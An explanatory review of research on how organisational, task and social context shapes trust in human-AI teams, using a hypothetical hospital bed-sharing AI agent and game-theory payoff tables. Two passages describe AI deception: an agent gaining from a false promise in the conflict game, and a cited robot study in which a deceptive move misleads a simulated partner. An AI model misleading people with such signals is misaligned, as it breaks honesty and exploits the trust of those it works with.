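# How organisational, task and social context shapes trust in human-AI teams, and how studies should document it

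## What trust in an AI teammate means and what counts as its context

In human-AI teaming, people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems share a task and depend on each other to finish it. Research on trust in such teams grew out of older work on automation, such as autopilots and the controllers in process plants. Researchers study when people let an AI act, when they overrule it, and whether they are right to. Much of this research focuses on the AI itself, such as how reliable it is or how well it explains its output. Trust also depends on the setting, including who introduced the AI, what colleagues think of it, what is at stake and who answers for the AI's mistakes.

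A field trial in Wisconsin illustrates how much the setting can matter. Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*. In February and March 2023, they tested the same AI model with the state regulator and an environmental advocacy group. The model searches satellite images for manure spread on winter fields, where it can run off into nearby water. Both organisations followed up the detections and confirmed them at similar rates. The advocacy group came away with a positive view of the model, but the regulator had little enthusiasm for using it longer, because 82% of the spreading that its staff confirmed fell outside the rules they enforce. The strict winter limits begin on 1 February and exempt farms with fewer than 1,000 animal units. Finding legal spreading is useful to a group that wants to measure environmental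 harm, but it takes up inspectors' time at an agency looking for violations.

Rothbacher and colleagues reported on usefulness, not trust. The two organisations also received differently filtered detections, and the advocacy group had helped develop the model, so the comparison is less controlled than an experiment. Even so, a difference in accuracy cannot explain why the two organisations responded to the model differently.

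### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The most common definition of trust in this field comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust therefore applies only when a person depends on the agent and has something to lose. Because the definition refers to a person's goals, two people with different goals can have good reason to trust the same machine to different degrees.

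An agent's trustworthiness consists of the qualities that would justify trusting it, whether or not anyone does. Lee and See sort the evidence for it into performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). People often have to start from purpose, because a new system has no track record. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with a high level of trust in its purpose.

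Reliance is the behaviour of letting the AI do or decide something. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this model, so it does not always lead to reliance. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on.

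People may also follow a system they don't trust. An insurance clerk may think her company's fraud detector is poor but still hold every payment it flags because her employer requires it. A researcher who measured her trust by her behaviour would give her the highest possible trust score. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes both this mismatch, in which people follow a system's outputs because procedures limit their alternatives, and the reverse, in which people who regard a system as trustworthy still decline its advice on a particular task.

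Some researchers divide reliance into compliance and reliance in the narrow sense. Compliance means acting because the system raised an alarm, such as a hazard warning. Reliance in the narrow sense means taking no action while the system indicates that all is normal. Lee and See cite experiments in which people were more cautious about compliance, so measurements of one behaviour may not predict the other.

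Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts an AI and what the AI can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers. A person can also judge a system correctly on average but misjudge individual functions. Lee and See therefore ask whether trust matches the capability of each function and changes as that capability changes from moment to moment.

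### The argument over the word "teammate"

A human-AI team has at least one person and one AI system that depend on each other's work and pursue a common goal. The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) emphasises interdependence. A soldier's gun, helmet and map improve the soldier's performance, but they are not members of the team. An AI counts as a team member only if it can do interdependent work and has some autonomy in doing it.

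Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers and found that the term "human-AI team" covered five distinct types of team. In one of the studies they discuss, a person and an AI used facial recognition to decide who could enter a restricted building. In another, two people and an AI flew reconnaissance photography missions. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings carry over from one type to another, and this doubt applies to findings about trust too.

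The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the word "teammate". According to the National Academies committee's account of his argument, the word promises more than designers can deliver and leaves users misled and disappointed. He prefers terms such as "supertool", which make clear that the AI serves the person's goals and that the person stays in control. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of frameworks for human-AI collaboration, warns that talk of teammates also suggests shared agency, which makes it unclear who is responsible. Shah (2025), in *Oil and Water*, also objects to "copilot" and "collaborative partner".

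The National Academies committee rejected the objection, though it granted that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of being effective teammates. It argued that the word "teammate" implies neither humanness nor equal authority, and that people keep control. It compared AI systems to working animals such as search dogs, which belong to rescue teams without doing the job as a human would. The committee thought the word worth keeping because it lets designers draw on decades of research into what makes teams work. Quandt (2023) replied that the committee's report never supplies a theory of what a team needs beyond interaction. The five types that Hughes and Habli found suggest that the field still lacks such a theory.

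An older experiment described by Lee and See is relevant to the worry about responsibility. Participants running a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to someone they believed was another operator, though the same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants who thought others saw them as less trustworthy were more likely to delegate to the supposed human, but not to the automatic controller. One explanation is that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but keep all of it when the partner is a machine. If that is right, a label that makes software seem like a colleague could change how responsible people feel for the result.

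Vendors now present products such as Claude Tag, Grok Bot and Slackbot as teammates, according to *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses the term because the industry does, without claiming that these products are persons. That seems sensible, but common use does not make the term neutral. *What's in a Name?* (2026) warns that use of the term has outpaced the evidence for it.

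### Three layers of context

"Context" can cover almost anything, so it helps to divide it by where the influence comes from. Many of the examples below concern adoption or willingness to use an AI, so they show how context affects behaviour and only indirectly how it affects trust.

The organisational layer includes mandates, rules, training and accountability. Staff may not use a tool even when their organisation introduces it. Pennsylvania adopted a risk assessment instrument to help judges identify candidates for alternative sentences, but *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), an interview study of 23 criminal judges and other officials, found that judges overwhelmingly ignore it and call it "useless". Unclear rules can also hold people back. In *Determinants of AI Scribe Adoption in Allied Health*, a clinician did not know whether there were procedures for the note-taking software, or what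 they might forbid. Training seems to help, though the evidence is weak. *Adoption of Large Language Model AI Tools in Everyday Tasks* compared administrators at three Chinese sites and found that the most frequent users worked at a hospital that offered lectures on AI. That hospital was also a leading academic centre, so the lectures may not be the reason.

Some scholars would go further and say that the organisation is part of what people trust. According to *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026), people trust an AI system together with the institutions and professionals around it and the arrangements for holding someone to account, rather than alone. On this view, a person who has experienced surveillance or discrimination may rationally distrust an AI that meets every formal ethical principle.

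The task layer covers stakes, workload and feedback. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* followed the introduction of an AI that sorts chest X-rays by urgency. Two doctors viewed the same AI differently. One worried about urgent cases on busy days, when a radiologist's report could take two or three hours, and said the AI had filled that gap. The other thought a wait of an hour and a half was "not too bad" and saw little point in the program.

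Workload can change how closely people watch a system. Lee and See review experiments in which operators with other duties tended to miss the failures of a highly reliable system, while operators who only monitored it caught almost all of them. A repeat of the work with experienced pilots and rarer faults gave the same result. Feedback also matters because people need evidence to revise their trust. An operator can check an AI that highlights possible targets against the raw image without relying on it. With automation that runs a pump, the operator has to hand over control to see how it performs, which may be why trust does not fully recover after such a system improves.

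The social layer consists of colleagues' opinions, reputation and roles. False alarms normally make people slower to respond to warnings, but in an experiment that Lee and See cite, gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect. Health professionals in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* also said that informal talk among colleagues made it easier to accept AI in cancer care. Roles affect trust too, as when people trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the title.

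The layers overlap, and a survey can assign an influence to the wrong one. *Medical Practitioners' Acceptance and Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* tested seven possible explanations for low uptake at a hospital in western China. Only social influence predicted doctors' willingness to adopt the technology, but follow-up interviews showed that few of the staff knew much about it. The study concluded that administrators had failed to buy the systems and train people to use them, which is an organisational cause behind what had appeared in the statistics as a social one.

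### From 2004 to 2022

Lee and See's diagram of how trust forms already included organisational structure, reputation and gossip, and they wrote that trust "does not develop in a vacuum". They also acknowledged that very little research had examined these influences on trust in automation. Their subtitle, *Designing for appropriate reliance*, suggests that the interest lay in design.

In 2015 Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed 127 studies and distinguished dispositional trust, a person's general tendency to trust; situational trust, which depends on the circumstances; and learned trust, which comes from experience with systems. Organisational conditions fit most naturally under situational trust. But Hoff and Bashir included only experiments with human subjects, so their model could cover organisational conditions only as far as someone had reproduced them in an experiment. In *Does the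 domain of technology impact user trust*, Pak and colleagues (2017) called the framework the most detailed of its kind on how the domain of use might matter, but found that it and competing frameworks addressed domain only implicitly.

By 2022 the National Academies committee saw two obstacles to progress. The first was the lack of research on organisational and social factors, including how people adapt, negotiate and align their goals. Lee and See had pointed out much the same gap eighteen years earlier. The second obstacle was that researchers define trust too narrowly. Many studies treat it as whatever makes people rely on a system or comply with it under risk, and some equate trust with reliance or compliance. The committee wanted researchers to study trust as a process that develops over many interactions and affects wider outcomes, and to measure cooperation and distrust in their own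 right.

Both complaints rest on the committee's reading of the literature, not on a count of studies. The second is still persuasive because it follows from definitions the field already accepts. If trust is an attitude and reliance a behaviour, researchers who record only behaviour cannot distinguish the insurance clerk from a colleague who believes in the fraud detector. The two would behave differently only once the employer dropped the rule. The committee also noted conflicting results on calibration, which means matching people's trust to a system's abilities. Calibration alone has not been enough to make people and systems perform better together.

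### Whether teammates share goals

Most research on trust in teams and automation assumes a shared goal, and the usual definitions of a team require one. The committee thought this assumption "merits examination". It was writing about military operations that span land, sea, air, space and computer networks, where a unit's local aims can conflict with broader strategy as new information arrives. It argued that people in such settings may distrust an AI that performs well, because the AI acts on a wider range of information than they can see.

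Suppose an AI assigns rescue helicopters across a region. A squadron leader with wounded soldiers asks for one, and the AI sends it to a larger group of casualties that he doesn't know about. The AI has done its job, and he may accurately understand how well it usually performs, but he distrusts it anyway. If he would agree with the choice after seeing the other reports, an explanation would restore his trust. If he would still want the helicopter for his own soldiers, an explanation would not help, because he and the commanders who set the AI's priorities want different things. The committee's wording does not distinguish between these two cases, which need different remedies.

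The committee presented this as its opinion, and its examples of AI teammates whose goals need examining came from fiction, among them HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The Wisconsin trial is a modest real example. The regulator's staff had confirmed that the model could find manure, but they had limited use for it because finding manure was only part of their job. The committee also wrote that effective teammates need aligned goals, but conceded that the meaning of goal alignment is unclear. A researcher who calls a person and an AI a team therefore still has to find out whose goals the AI serves and where they conflict with those of the people working with it. The committee calls these surroundings the goal environment. It proposed describing decisions within that environment with situation structures, which are tables showing two agents' options and the outcome for each agent under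 every combination of choices.

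## How the payoffs of a decision determine what trust does

The National Academies committee took the idea of situation structures from Erin Chiou and John Lee's review *Trusting Automation* (2023, first published online in 2021). Lee also co-wrote the 2004 review that gave the field its usual definition of trust. That earlier review describes a person who supervises a machine, receives information about it and decides how far to rely on it. Chiou and Lee start instead from a person and an AI whose choices affect each other's results. They argue that designers should support a continuing process in which the two adjust to each other, and that maximising trust is the wrong goal and even calibrating it is too narrow.

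Their account builds on the idea of situation structures from interdependence theory, which the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut developed to explain how people in relationships influence one another. Rusbult and Van Lange (2003), in *Interdependence, Interaction, and Relationships*, describe six dimensions on which situations between two people differ. One is control, meaning whether a person's result depends on her own choice, on her partner's or on the two together. People do not always follow the immediate payoffs, because long-term goals or concern for a partner can change how much they value an outcome. The theory calls this process transformation. Razin and Feigh (2019), in *Toward Interactional Trust for Humans and Automation*, extended the theory to machines, using payoffs to identify which one-on-one interactions require trust.

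Chiou and Lee divide the process of trusting into four parts: the decision situation, the signals agents send and interpret (semiotics), the sequence of interactions, and the strategy each agent follows over that sequence. All four sit within the goal environment. An invented example can show how they fit together.

### One decision with three sets of payoffs

In this hypothetical example, a manager runs one hospital ward and an AI agent manages the beds of the ward next door. Every evening, each decides whether to lend spare capacity to the other ward or keep it in reserve, without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs are made-up points for how well each ward copes overnight. The agent's points are its score on whatever measure the hospital has set it to maximise. In the tables below, the manager's points come first.

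In the assurance version, pooling beds works best, but only if both wards do it.

| Assurance | Agent lends | Agent keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager lends | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Manager keeps | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Keeping her beds always yields the manager 3 points. Lending them yields 4 if the agent lends too and 0 if it doesn't. If she thinks the agent will lend with probability *p*, she expects 4*p* points from lending, so lending is the better choice only when *p* is above 3/4. A manager who is 70% sure of the agent expects 2.8 points and should keep her beds. At 80% she expects 3.2 and should lend, so this small change in her confidence changes what happens on both wards.

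The conflict version has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known problem in game theory.

| Conflict | Agent lends | Agent keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager lends | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Manager keeps | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Lending now takes one point from the lender and gives the other ward three, whatever the other ward does. In a single round, a ward therefore scores more by keeping than by lending. It gets 4 points instead of 3 if the other ward lends, and 1 instead of 0 if the other ward keeps. Game theorists say that keeping dominates lending. If both wards reason this way, each gets 1 point, although each would have got 3 if both had lent.

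Now suppose the two wards have already agreed to exchange patients and only have to choose the same time, because the porters need staff at both ends.

| Pure coordination | Agent chooses 2 pm | Agent chooses 6 pm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager chooses 2 pm | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Manager chooses 6 pm | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

The manager has to predict the agent's choice, but she has no reason to worry about its goals. A shared timetable would solve the problem whether or not she trusts the agent.

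Chiou's doctoral thesis, *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience* (2016), which Lee supervised, compares a pure coordination payoff table with a prisoner's dilemma to distinguish coordination from cooperation. Agents coordinate when their goals agree and they fit their actions together, and they cooperate when their goals differ and they give up some individual benefit for a greater joint one. By these definitions, only the conflict version calls for cooperation. The assurance version is a coordination problem because both sides like the same outcome best, although the option that can lead to it is also the riskier one.

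According to Chiou and Lee, trust directly affects the immediate outcome in cooperation, while in coordination its benefits mostly accumulate in the relationship. The bed tables suggest instead that trust has its most direct effect in the assurance version. In a single round of the conflict version, a manager who cares only about her own ward should keep her beds even if she is certain that the agent will lend. Trusting the agent would only lead her to conclude that she can take advantage of it. Trust can lead her to lend in this version only if she and the agent expect to meet again or if she cares about the other ward.

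Lending costs the manager's ward one point and gives the other ward three, so she should lend if she values a point for the other ward at more than a third of a point for her own. The hospital could produce the same change by judging both wards on their combined score. That total is 6 if both lend, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does, so lending becomes the better choice for each. The National Academies committee mentions performance measures of this kind as a way to encourage cooperation between units. Organisational context thus enters the theory through the payoffs. A new bonus scheme could change whether the manager lends even if she, the AI and its accuracy all stayed the same, so payoff tables are also useful in the records of a study.

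### Signals, repetition and strategy

The manager can't tell from the payoffs what the agent will do tonight, so she looks for signals. Suppose that in the assurance version she thinks there is a 60% chance that the agent will lend, which is too low for her to lend. Then she sees a message that the agent has reserved a bed for her ward. If this message always appears when the agent is going to lend, and a quarter of the time when the agent is going to keep, her estimate should rise to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25), or about 86%. Lending is now worth 3.4 points on average, and she should do it. If the message appeared half the time when the agent was going to keep, her estimate would rise only to 75%, and she would be indifferent.

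How much the manager should believe the same message depends partly on the payoffs. She should believe it less in the conflict version, where an agent that keeps its beds scores 4 if she lends and only 1 if she doesn't. A system built to maximise its own ward's score therefore does better by sending a false promise. In the assurance version a false promise gains it nothing, because keeping its beds scores 3 whether or not she lends.

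Actions can also serve as signals. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) modelled a robot and a person moving a table together. One version of the robot began by pulling the table away from the goal. The simulated person inferred that the robot had little interest in reaching the goal and did the rest of the work. This move was wasteful in itself, but both had a better total payoff than with the other robots tested. The simulated person was still misled, so a good joint result does not prove that a signal was honest.

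Repeated interactions give the manager better evidence, but some are much more informative than others. Psychologists use the term strain test for a situation in which the helper has to give something up to help a partner, and passing such a test strengthens trust. An agent that lends a bed in the conflict version passes one, because it would have scored a point more by keeping the bed. Turning up at the agreed transfer time is not a strain test, since the agent also gains from the match. The manager may therefore learn less about the agent's priorities from ten smooth transfers than from one bed lent on a night when both wards are nearly full.

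Repetition also changes which choice earns more points. In the conflict version, suppose that after each night the two face the decision again with probability *d*, and that both keep their beds for good after a single refusal. Refusing to lend gains one point tonight (4 instead of 3) and loses two on every later night (1 instead of 3). The expected number of later nights is *d*/(1 − *d*), so lending is at least as good as refusing when 2*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1, or *d* ≥ 1/3.

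This shows that lending can last, but not that it will, because two sides that never lend have no reason to start. In theory, the protection also disappears if the trial has a known last night. Keeping is the better choice that night because no one can retaliate afterwards. That makes keeping the better choice on the night before too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first night.

Permanent retaliation is a harsh strategy, because one mistaken refusal ends the lending forever. Chiou, who later varied the rules of exchange in a simulated hospital, discusses a milder strategy, tit-for-tat, in which an agent cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. With the points used here, tit-for-tat sustains lending under the same condition, a one-in-three chance of another round. She also describes research on how emergency departments deal with other hospital units when demand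 rises. Some act defensively, for instance by borrowing resources before they need them, without regard for the other unit. Some withdraw and manage alone because sharing seems too burdensome. Others create a pool of resources that several units can use.

But someone has to lend first, before any record justifies it. Collins and Juvina (2021), in *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary*, argue against the field's consensus that miscalibrated trust only does harm. Such trust may be needed to restart an exchange after a run of refusals. A manager whose trust exactly matched the agent's recent record would never lend again, and so would never find out that the hospital had since changed the agent's settings.

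### When relying on a worse AI pays

Payoffs also matter when the person and the AI have no conflict. Chiou and Lee point out that it can make sense for a person to rely on an AI that does a task worse than she would, if this frees her to attend to something more important.

Suppose the manager has two jobs, forecasting discharges and spotting patients whose condition is getting worse. When she does both, she gets 90% of the forecasts and 70% of the patient checks right. The AI gets 85% of the forecasts right. If she leaves the forecasts to it, she has more time for the patients, and her accuracy on the patient checks rises to 85%. For every hundred decisions of each kind, she and the AI together get 170 right (85 + 85), compared with 160 (90 + 70) when she does both jobs herself. Delegating would increase the total as long as the AI got more than 75% of the forecasts right.

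Delegation adds five forecasting errors per hundred and removes fifteen errors in checking patients, so it does more harm than good if a forecasting error is more than three times as harmful as a missed patient. The benefit also depends on the manager using the time she saves to check patients. If she keeps checking the AI's forecasts, her accuracy with patients may not rise much.

In this example, a researcher who recorded only the forecasts would see a person accepting advice from a system less accurate than she is, and would probably call it overtrust. But the researcher can't tell whether that reliance is a mistake without knowing what else the person was doing.

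### When calibration makes no difference

If a person knows when to trust an AI and when to trust herself, the two should do better together than either would alone, but only if they make different mistakes. Chiou and Lee use situation structures to argue that trust calibration does not matter when the person's and the automation's performance are highly correlated.

A manager and an AI might each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If they get exactly the same questions wrong, they never disagree, so she scores 80% whichever answer she follows, and even perfect knowledge of the AI's abilities would not change that. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 4% of questions (0.2 × 0.2), so at least one is right on 96%. They disagree on 32% of questions, and her choice between the two answers matters only on these.

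Even then, 96% is the upper limit. Knowing that the AI is right 80% of the time doesn't help her decide between their answers when they disagree, because she is right equally often. She needs some way to tell which of them is right on that particular question.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an experiment with 72 people. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then chose between their own prediction and an AI's. On their own they were right 65% of the time, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw how confident the AI was in each case. They followed it more often when its confidence was high, as people with well-calibrated trust should, but their final answers were no more accurate than those of participants who didn't see its confidence.

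Zhang and colleagues suggest that people's errors overlapped too much with the AI's. When the AI's confidence was high, people rarely disagreed with it. When its confidence was low, the cases were hard for people too, so their own answers were no better. Some participants also knew a fact that the AI lacked, the marital status of the person in each case, but this made no significant difference to their final accuracy. The study had only nine people in each of its eight conditions and did not vary the overlap directly, so overlap is a likely but untested explanation.

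*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap on a larger scale, comparing people and AI on 3,957 questions about topics such as factual accuracy, bias and unsafe behaviour by AI agents. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, were right on 62.5% of the questions, and the AI model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. At least one of the two was right on 78.0%. Independent errors would have given about 87%, so the errors partly overlapped. A team that always chose the right answer when either the group or the AI had it would still gain almost 13 points over the AI alone.

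Shi and colleagues could not gain those points. They tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and pairings to decide when to use the human answer. Even with the best rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Showing people the AI's suggestions also seemed to increase the overlap in errors. On questions that the AI got wrong, unassisted groups were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for groups that had seen three candidate answers from the same AI. The comparison was observational, so the suggestions may not explain the whole difference, but it suggests that how a person and an AI work together may change how much their errors overlap.

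The overlap between human and AI errors can vary widely with the task. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96. For forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments, it was 0.22. The higher correlation may partly reflect events that no one could have foreseen, which make every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

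Byun and Wilder also prove that when a person doesn't know exactly how good the AI is, overlap between her errors and the AI's limits when she can safely use it. Let γ be the largest covariance she considers possible between her errors and the AI's, and δ the smallest she considers possible between the AI's forecasts and the truth. Let *n* be the share of the variance in her own forecasts that is noise. She can be sure of improving on her own forecasts only if γ < δ*n*. The more the errors overlap, the better the AI or the worse her own forecasts must be to meet this condition. Overlap limits her this much because she is uncertain about the AI's quality. If she knew exactly how her forecasts, the AI's and the truth were related, any new information from the AI would help her.

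People can also make worse decisions with an AI when they don't notice that its evidence overlaps with their own. If the manager and the AI have both read the same admissions figures, the manager may mistake the AI's agreement for a second opinion. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who counts shared evidence twice. With little overlap, she still gains from the AI. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes her decisions worse, but a more capable one improves them. With high overlap, the assisted person is never the best choice, and as the AI's ability rises, the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone. This is a theoretical result about someone who never learns to discount the AI's advice, so training might change it.

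### Responsivity as an alternative goal

Since neither more trust nor better-calibrated trust guarantees a better result, Chiou and Lee propose that designers aim instead for responsivity, which is how well an AI adapts its behaviour to the person and the situation. The National Academies committee thought responsivity might be more useful for teams than transparency. A transparent bed agent would show the manager why it had refused her a bed, while a responsive one would also reconsider when she reported that two patients were on their way from surgery. The committee links responsivity to directability, the ability of each party to influence the other's behaviour.

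Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee turned the idea into five draft criteria in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the ward.

| Criterion | What the AI should do | Example on the ward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability | Have the information, time and equipment that the task needs, and report promptly when it lacks them | The agent warns that the last hour of admissions data is missing |
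| Human-centred | Anticipate the person's needs and notice when she misses something | It points out a discharge that she has overlooked |
| Collaboration | Make clear who does what, and take initiative when that suits the situation | It and the manager both know who confirms a transfer |
| Contextualisation | Monitor its surroundings and changes in its own capabilities | It revises its forecast when a nearby hospital closes its emergency department |
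| Prioritisation | Put shared goals first, even when they conflict with the person's own | It refuses her a bed that another ward needs more |

Most of the criteria require the AI to adapt to the person it works with, but prioritisation can require it to refuse that person's request. Chiou and Jessica Lee give the commander's goals as an example of shared goals. In a hospital, management would probably decide which goals counted as shared, so the AI could turn down the ward manager, just as the squadron leader was refused a helicopter. A high responsivity score would then mean that the AI served the organisation well, but not necessarily the ward manager.

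The project's own experts drew up a list of 15 issues and grouped them into the five criteria. To check the criteria, the team searched the research literature, found 2,981 titles and marked 315 as highly relevant. Chiou and Jessica Lee report substantial support for each criterion and no studies that revealed a gap, although some details, such as the importance of feedback, were much easier to support than others. This early check is fairly weak because the list came before the search, and search terms such as "adaptability" and "trust" tend to find studies in which adaptability matters.

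*Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), an experiment with 80 people, gives some independent support. It varied a robot's competence and its attentiveness to the person working with it, and concluded that attentiveness could maintain trust in a robot that made mistakes. Not everyone reacted this way, and one participant lost all confidence after a single error. If attentiveness keeps trust high despite poor performance, people could trust an attentive AI more than they should.

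### Objections to the account

An AI has no stake of its own and does not suffer when a ward runs out of beds, so the second number in each cell can look fictional. Schäfer, Esterbauer and Kubicek (2024), in *Trusting robots*, accordingly define trust in robots as an asymmetric relation and focus on the person who trusts. *Does human-robot trust need reciprocity?* (2021) argues instead that researchers have simply assumed that trust in machines needs no reciprocity, and that people may trust a robot more when it shows trust in them.

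The AI does not need feelings to have a place in the payoff table, because its number only has to describe what its behaviour tends to achieve. If the hospital scores the agent on its own ward's waiting times, the agent may hold on to beds as a self-interested manager would. Chiou adds that people who know a machine is an object may still respond to it in the moment as if it were acting for itself.

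This reply works for predicting behaviour, but less well for strain tests. A human colleague who gives up a bed reveals priorities that will probably last. When an AI agent gives one up, the patients and staff of its ward bear the loss, and a software update could reverse the agent's priorities overnight. The manager has learned about the objective that someone set for the agent, and she needs to know who can change it.

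Real payoffs are also unknown, because hospitals don't assign points to lending beds. Chiou acknowledges that real decisions often consist of many smaller ones that a simple table cannot represent. Some of the analysis doesn't require exact numbers. In the conflict version, keeping dominates as long as it beats lending against both of the other side's choices, whatever the size of the gap. The thresholds are more sensitive to the exact payoffs. If keeping yielded 2 points in the assurance version instead of 3, the manager would need to be only 50% sure of the agent, not 75%. The table is therefore better for identifying the kind of problem than for predicting how much trust will be enough.

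Researchers also have to learn how the people involved see the payoffs, because a manager who cares about the next ward in effect faces different payoffs from those on paper. The National Academies committee recommended field studies, including anthropological ones, to find out which situations actually occur in a workplace. This is sound advice, but field studies take much longer than drawing up a four-cell payoff table.

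A payoff table for two agents also leaves out everyone else. If six wards each either lend or keep, there are 64 possible combinations. The manager may also have heard about the agent from colleagues long before she deals with it. The committee acknowledged that two-agent models cannot capture how distrust spreads through a network by reputation, and called for research on teams of three to eight, teams of teams and larger networks.

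The AI may not be a single agent either. Barrett-Taylor and Byrne, in *A Relational Approach to Trust-Building*, describe AI as "not a unitary actor" but an object that depends on relations between its components. If one supplier's software managed the beds of all six wards, a refusal on one ward could reasonably affect trust on the other five. Defenders of two-agent models reply that a pair is the smallest unit in which cooperation and competition can occur. This justifies starting with pairs but not applying the results to a whole hospital.

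The most practical objection is that the account has been hard to turn into measurements. Chiou and Jessica Lee accept this criticism and propose responsivity as the answer, since researchers can rate a quality of a machine more easily than they can test a worldview. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, also sees benefits in letting several definitions coexist. This may suit a field that covers both autopilots and chatbots, but it makes studies harder to compare.

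*Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems* (Jessica Lee, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) presents the rating tool the team had developed by September 2025. The tool has six criteria instead of the earlier five, with communication now separate. Users rate how well the machine does on each item, how much the item matters and how often it comes up. In a survey, machines scored higher on a task that suited them than on one that did not.

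The team also designed a study in which 110 people search hundreds of news documents for a terrorist threat with the help of a language model that is either high or low in responsivity. In pilot data, participants gave higher ratings to the version designed to be more responsive, which shows that they noticed the difference. The study was also meant to test whether responsivity is related to trust and performance, but the pilot results do not answer either question. The pilot data also contain signs that some participants copied and pasted their responses.

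## Experiments that vary the social setting

Experiments can include the rest of the team, which a two-agent payoff table leaves out. Researchers vary who belongs to a team, what its members believe about each other, or how an AI treats the people around it, and then measure trust. Trust in a whole team is harder to define than trust in a single machine, so it helps to start with a theory of what to measure.

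### Trust in a member, a pair and a team

*Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams* (Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues, 2024) argues that people in a team form trust towards each member, each pair of members and the team as a whole. Its example is a team of two people and two AI agents, which contains six pairs. Each member can have a view of the three other members, all six pairs (including the three they don't belong to) and the team, which makes ten attitudes per member and forty in the team. A questionnaire that only asks people whether they trust the AI captures very few of these attitudes.

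In this theory, trust at every level consists of two beliefs. One is about trustworthiness, which combines ability, integrity (being consistent and principled) and benevolence (caring about the good of the team). The other is about the trust relationship itself. The levels also affect each other. Trust in members and pairs shapes trust in the team, and so does trust in pairs that a person observes but does not belong to. For example, a doctor who sees that a nurse distrusts an AI may trust it less herself, even if she has had no bad experience with it.

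The theory also treats AI agents as trusting parties. For example, an AI might estimate whether a nurse is too tired after a night shift to do a task, although its "trust" is then only a number it computes.

Ulfert and colleagues limited the theory to how trust begins, leaving out changes over time and the effects of the task and the organisation. They had little evidence to build on. Of the 186 articles their search found from 2000 to 2021, four dealt with mutual trust or trust in the whole team, and only two of those were experiments. The theory is also difficult to refute, because they claim that the levels affect each other without specifying how strongly or under what conditions.

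### A colleague's opinion of the AI

In *You, Me, and the AI* (2025), Erengin, Briker and de Jong tested whether trust in an AI passes from one colleague to another. They ran an online experiment in which people with work experience judged the trustworthiness of a disembodied AI, and an observational study, with incentives, of how participants behaved towards an embodied one. In both studies, a human teammate's trust in the AI strongly predicted the participant's own, but this link disappeared when participants considered the teammate less trustworthy.

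The researchers drew on social cognitive theory, which holds that people learn by watching others as well as from their own experience. A colleague's opinion is useful evidence only if she can tell reliable systems from unreliable ones. Suppose a new employee thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI is reliable. If her colleague endorses 90% of reliable systems and 30% of unreliable ones, an endorsement should raise that estimate to 75%. If the colleague endorses every system, the estimate should stay at 50%.

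The experiment supports a causal claim better than the observational study does. Teammates see the same AI, so if it performs well, both may come to trust it without influencing each other. The observational study cannot rule this out, but an experiment can vary what participants learn about a colleague's opinion while keeping the AI the same. The causal evidence therefore concerns judgements of trustworthiness, and the evidence on behaviour is correlational. The link between teammates' trust in the AI disappears when they distrust each other, which offers some further support for social influence, since shared experience alone should make them agree either way. But people who distrust each other may also talk less or notice different things about the AI.

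If influence of this kind is common, testing people one at a time will miss part of how trust forms at work. A respected colleague's opinion could lower a whole team's trust in a good system or raise it in a bad one. A manager's endorsement may work the same way, though a manager can also require people to use the AI whatever they think of it.

### Two people or three

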